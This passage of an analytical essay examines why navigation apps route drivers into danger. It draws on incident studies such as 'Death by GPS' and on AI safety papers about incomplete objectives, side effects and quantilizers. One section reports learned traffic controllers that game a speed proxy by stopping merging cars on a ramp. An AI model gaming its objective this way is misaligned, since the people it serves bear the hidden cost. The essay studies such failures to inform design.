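| San Antonio, 2026 | Probably travel time | A rule to stop for deep water | Nobody; the vehicle was empty | Waymo, whose vehicle detected the water | A hard constraint |
| A9 in Scotland, 2026 | Driver's time | The fact that the road was open | Villagers and drivers | Google, from phones still on the A9 | Checking the closure first |

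The failures are of four kinds, and some cases involve more than one:

- The route cost lacked a term. Travel time did not reflect the slope of Baxter Street, or the risk of attack on the shortcut through Nyanga, near Cape Town's airport.
- A proxy broke down in rare conditions, as speed did on the evacuated streets of Bel-Air and the snowbound roads of the Sierra.
- The map was out of date or wrong, as it was for the bridges in Hickory and near Bareilly and for the A9.
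- The route imposed costs on outsiders, such as Leonia's residents and the crews clearing snow in the Sierra.

The Gothuruth and Oxnard cases are hard to classify, because the car in Gothuruth may have left the app's route before it reached the river, and the truck driver in Oxnard had a suitable route.

### Wrong data or the wrong objective?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper on accidents in machine learning, distinguishes harm caused by a wrong objective, which can occur even with unlimited data, from harm caused by a system that has the right objective but acts on poor data. By this distinction, the objective was wrong in any case in the table where the program would still have chosen the bad route with perfect information about every road.

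In six of the eleven cases, an app with accurate data would have avoided the danger while still choosing the fastest route. It would not have sent drivers over the missing bridges in Hickory and near Bareilly, because they could not be crossed in any amount of time. Realistic travel times would have ruled out the Mojave track and the snowbound roads in the Sierra. Correct closure data would have kept drivers out of Bel-Air and kept others on the A9. Accurate data would not have helped Leonia or Baxter Street, and might have made things worse there, because better traffic data helps an app find shortcuts. In San Antonio, the vehicle had already detected the water but had no rule requiring it to stop.

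By this count most of the cases are map errors, and travel time is a reasonable objective as long as the map is right. This position also has a practical advantage, because everyone agrees that a map should not show a bridge that no longer exists, but people disagree about how many extra minutes of driving a quiet street is worth.

But Bel-Air shows a weakness in the argument. The evacuated streets really were quick to drive, so perfect travel times would not have kept drivers out, and only the closure would have. Travel time reflects a danger only if the danger slows or stops most drivers, and more data would not change that.

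The opposing position is that treating missing data as safe is a design choice, because a program needs some number for an unmeasured road and its designers choose that number. Suppose a 10-kilometer track has no speed data. Four in five such tracks take 12 minutes, and the rest take an hour. A paved road to the same place takes 18 minutes.

| How the program fills the gap | Estimate for the track | Route chosen |
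|---|---|---|
| Typical time for such tracks | 12 minutes | Track |
| Average time for such tracks | 21.6 minutes | Paved road |
| Worst likely time | 60 minutes | Paved road |

All three versions use the same map and minimize the same quantity, but only one sends drivers down the track. If the track turns out to be impassable, blaming only the missing data would be misleading.

This argument is strongest for the Mojave, where Google could have known in advance that its estimate for an unpaved track was uncertain. It is weakest for Bareilly because, if nobody had told Google about the broken bridge, Google had no way to tell it from thousands of sound ones, and an app that treated every bridge as possibly broken would be useless. Hickory lies between the two, since the map was still wrong two years after a resident reported the error.

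### A study of 158 incidents

The eleven cases cannot show which kind of failure is most common, because most of them became known for being unusual. *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) examined a larger collection. Police departments and national agencies confirmed that no official dataset existed, so the team searched a news database for English-language articles from 2010 onward. Removing opinion columns and duplicates from the 408 relevant articles left 158, each about a different incident.

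Two members of the team with degrees in both geography and computer science classified each incident by its cause, seriousness, road surface and other features. They first classified the same 40 articles separately to see whether they agreed. Their agreement on the technological cause was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The articles describe 52 deaths. Crashes made up 57% of the incidents, and vehicles got stranded or stuck in another 20%. Strandings were especially common on dirt roads and in severe weather, as in the Mojave and the Sierra.

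Lin and colleagues found that missing or incorrect facts about a road contributed to 64 incidents, or 53% of the 120 whose cause they could identify. The other 38 articles contained too little information to identify a cause, so the true share of the whole collection could be anywhere from 41% to 65%.

In most of the 64 incidents, the map contained the road but lacked something a driver needed to know about it. The road's physical characteristics, such as its surface or width, were the problem in 30 incidents, and the clearance under a bridge or other obstacle was the problem in 17. Temporary blockages accounted for only three. Lin and colleagues suspect that map companies were adding roads faster than they could describe them. They recommend leaving a road out of the network until the company has good data on at least the road's type and clearance height.

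This finding supports both positions, because the maps were incomplete and the companies had also chosen to include roads they knew little about in their routes. It also fits the Mojave case, in which the track existed but was far worse than the app's estimate implied.

Many of the deaths had little to do with the choice of route. Distraction contributed to 21 of the fatal incidents, and in five of these the driver was using a feature not needed for navigation. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, which even a perfect formula for scoring routes would not have prevented.

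The study may also help explain wrong turns like the one in Oxnard. In three incidents, people drove along a railroad track parallel to a road. Navigation software corrects small errors in a car's position by moving it to the nearest road on the map. Lin and colleagues think this correction probably made the drivers appear to be on the road when they were on the track.

### Why news reports cannot give a rate

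Calculating how often navigation apps endanger people requires the number of incidents and the number of trips, and news articles provide neither. Reporters are more likely to cover a death than an inconvenience, which distorts even comparisons among reported incidents. Lin and colleagues found 44 fatal incidents and 39 that caused only significant inconvenience. If newspapers reported half of the fatal incidents but only one in 50 of the minor ones, the real numbers would be 88 and 1,950.

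There is also a bias in the other direction, because if a driver dies alone and nobody finds out that they were following an app's route, the news report will not mention the app. The study also has little evidence about places like Kerala or Uttar Pradesh, since 97% of the articles came from five English-speaking countries.

Later databases that draw on the news have similar limits. *Google Maps Error Strands Tourists in Australian Wilderness for a Week* (2024), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes two German tourists whom Google Maps sent onto a closed dirt road. The AI-generated summary counts the case as an AI incident partly because Google Maps uses AI to generate routes. That does not show that AI caused this error, which could have happened because the closure was missing from the map data.

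Even a reliable count would not show whether the apps make driving more dangerous overall. Without them, some people would get lost on the same roads with a paper map, or fail to find a hospital. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that navigation technology has probably saved many lives. News reports can help us learn how apps fail, but not estimate how often they do.

### Why drivers follow bad directions

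Amodei and colleagues argue that a system that only makes recommendations has relatively little potential to cause harm compared with one that acts directly. A driver can reject a bad route, but many drivers cannot tell that it is bad. One woman who drove into a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all." Among the incidents where Lin and colleagues could determine whether the driver was local, 78% involved a driver from outside the area.

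Trusting the app is usually sensible. Someone who has followed its directions 1,000 times without trouble has good evidence that dangerous routes are rare, probably fewer than 3 in 1,000. But nearly all of those trips took place on ordinary roads on ordinary days, so they are weak evidence about the safety of a detour in a dust storm.

This explains overreliance better than carelessness does, though it does not excuse a driver who goes around a barricade. It also explains why general reminders to pay attention do little good. A reminder that appears on every trip gives the driver no reason to be more careful on a dangerous one.

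Lin and colleagues suggest a separate mode for people driving outside their home region. It could favor highways and simple intersections and turn off features such as restaurant searches while the car is moving. The app would then rely less on local knowledge the driver lacks. Lin and colleagues also predicted that road and weather data would become more important in automated cars, and Waymo's trouble with floodwater has since supported this.

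### Indifference to what the objective omits

Amodei and colleagues use the term "negative side effects" for harm to things that an objective does not mention. In their example, a robot gets a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. A program with such an objective may cause major damage for a tiny gain. Sending commuters past Leonia's driveways to save each of them three minutes is similar.

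One proposed remedy is to penalize a system for changing its surroundings. This requires a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the system. For navigation apps, nobody has a reliable one. The Berkeley model and the simulations of Italian cities assume different baselines, so apps add traffic to side streets in the first and remove it in the second. An app would therefore be penalized under one baseline for the same routes that would earn it a reward under the other.

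### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more pessimistic result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by a list of attributes that people value, and assume that people are better off with more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. A program then maximizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

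Their first theorem states that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the program could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

An example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes this concrete. It has two attributes, which could stand for the speed of traffic (x) and the quiet of the streets (y). People value their sum, x + y, and resources limit them to combinations where

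2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Suppose both start at 3, for a total of 6. A program that maximizes speed alone will reduce quiet as far as it can. The result depends on how far quiet can fall:

| Lowest possible quiet | Final speed | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Speed hardly changes from row to row, but people end up much worse off. The second theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* shows more generally that, under certain conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's well-being below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

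Neth points out that this last condition matters greatly. If both attributes start at 2 and neither can fall below 0, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so maximizing speed leaves people slightly better off. The theorems also describe only the long run. Neth therefore proposes a simpler condition, which is that optimizing the proxy will eventually do harm if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one.

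### Does routing meet the assumptions?

Routing meets some of these assumptions. The routing objective omits things that people value, and a driver's safety can fall very low. Nearly everyone would prefer arriving late to dying on the way, so safety also satisfies Neth's condition.

But the proof also requires that a program can always gain speed by giving up a little more safety, and roads generally don't allow that. A freeway is usually both faster and safer per mile than a back road, and a route over a missing bridge saves no time. Some routes do trade safety for speed, such as the faster but riskier ones in the Texas study, but these trade-offs are limited to the roads that exist.

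The optimization is also limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that a program improves a fixed proxy as far as possible and reshapes the world as it does so. An app compares a finite number of routes and stops at the fastest. It cannot build a more dangerous road to save more time. The app's users together can change traffic on a street, but a shortcut loses its advantage as it fills up, which limits how much quiet the residents can lose. Companies also revise the route cost whenever they add a closure or a penalty.

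The theorem therefore does not apply to ordinary routing, and its prediction that safety will fall as low as possible is clearly false for most trips. The idea of side effects fits the cases better. A program that doesn't account for danger usually chooses safe roads because fast roads are usually safe. It can send drivers into danger when the road that looks fastest is unsafe. In Bel-Air, the evacuation made dangerous streets look faster, and in the Mojave, the storm slowed the freeway until a bad track seemed better.

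Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. A program can leave the omitted attributes as they are, or people can revise the proxy regularly. Revision works only if the world changes little between revisions. A map company can easily correct its map when a bridge has been missing for years. If an underpass floods within 20 minutes, the correction will often come too late, so the car or its driver also has to be able to stop.

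### One wrong number

Most of the cases involve a wrong value for a road, not just an omitted attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies how much error of this kind a program can tolerate. In its example, a program controls two switches at a railroad junction, which can be set in four ways. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. If the program rates the first three correctly but rates the collision at 1, it will choose the collision.

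Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, even one wrong value can be enough to cause a catastrophe. They do not show that such an error is likely. In routing, however, an error is more likely to matter because the search favors roads whose estimated travel times are far too short, as it did in the Mojave.

The paper favors designs that optimize less aggressively, such as a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose the detour that looks fastest is impassable. If an app spread 1,000 drivers evenly over the five best detours, about 200 would take the bad one instead of all 1,000, and the rest might lose a few minutes. But the app would still send those 200 onto an impassable track, whereas checking the track first would protect everyone.

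### Testing for what the objective leaves out

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty objectives into three kinds. An objective can give a consideration too little weight, as when a route planner adds a penalty of only 2 minutes for a dirt track, which may be too low. It can measure the wrong thing, such as speed instead of whether a road is passable. Or it can cover too small an area, as in the paper's example of a city that monitors speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

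They also trained programs to control simulated cars joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the programs maximized average speed. Smaller models let the cars merge, while larger ones stopped them on the ramp. This kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast but left those on the ramp stuck. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same behavior in a version of this simulation.

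An ordinary routing program does not learn tricks of this kind, and a faster computer running the same exact search will find an equally fast route. The closest equivalent to a larger model is a larger map, because each added road gives the search another option. A faulty objective also does not always do harm. Of the nine that Pan and colleagues tested, only five led to worse results by the true measure.

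Designers need to test for omissions because it is hard to predict which ones will matter. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes judging a system partly by requirements that were not part of its training. A map company could replay the day of the Mojave dust storm and compute routes for everyone on the freeway. It could count how many routes used unpaved roads that nobody had recently driven from end to end, and how many cars were sent down each residential street. The routing objective includes neither number, so a bad result would reveal a problem that travel times don't show, though the test would cover only the requirements somebody thought of.

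### When caution causes harm

Treating every doubtful road as closed can also cause harm, so it is not a simple fix for the risk of treating missing data as safe. deCourville (2026) reported in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* that when Google Maps wrongly showed the A9 as closed, two-way traffic filled a single-lane road and some drivers had to reverse to get out. Loupia (2026) reported in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that people in three villages could not leave their homes.

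Google Maps has caused similar trouble in Germany by showing open roads as closed. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country were closed* describes traffic jams during a busy holiday in 2025. For more than half a day on March 10, 2026, the app wrongly showed part of the A3 highway near Wiesbaden as closed. City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours* says the diverted traffic hit the inner city hardest at rush hour, and the head of its transportation department criticized Google for taking so long to correct the error.

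Warnings do less damage than closures because drivers can ignore them, but drivers who see too many warnings learn to ignore them. In October 2026, Google Maps users noticed reports of crashes and other hazards staying on the map for hours or days. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) gives examples from around Chicago, Indianapolis, Minneapolis and Iowa City.

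Suppose a city has 10 real hazards and the map shows all of them, along with 2 that are already gone. A driver who sees an alert has an 83% chance of finding a hazard. If the map shows 90 outdated alerts instead of 2, the chance falls to 10%, although the app still reports every real hazard. McNeal reports no crashes caused by the fault, so the harm to drivers is a reasonable inference, not a measured effect.

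Normally, the app asks other drivers whether a hazard is still there, and the report expires if nobody confirms it. That works well on a busy street, but on a remote road, a report of a washed-out section could expire because nobody has driven past. How long a report lasts should depend on the type of hazard as well as on whether anyone confirms it, since a crash usually clears within hours, while a bridge can be out for years.
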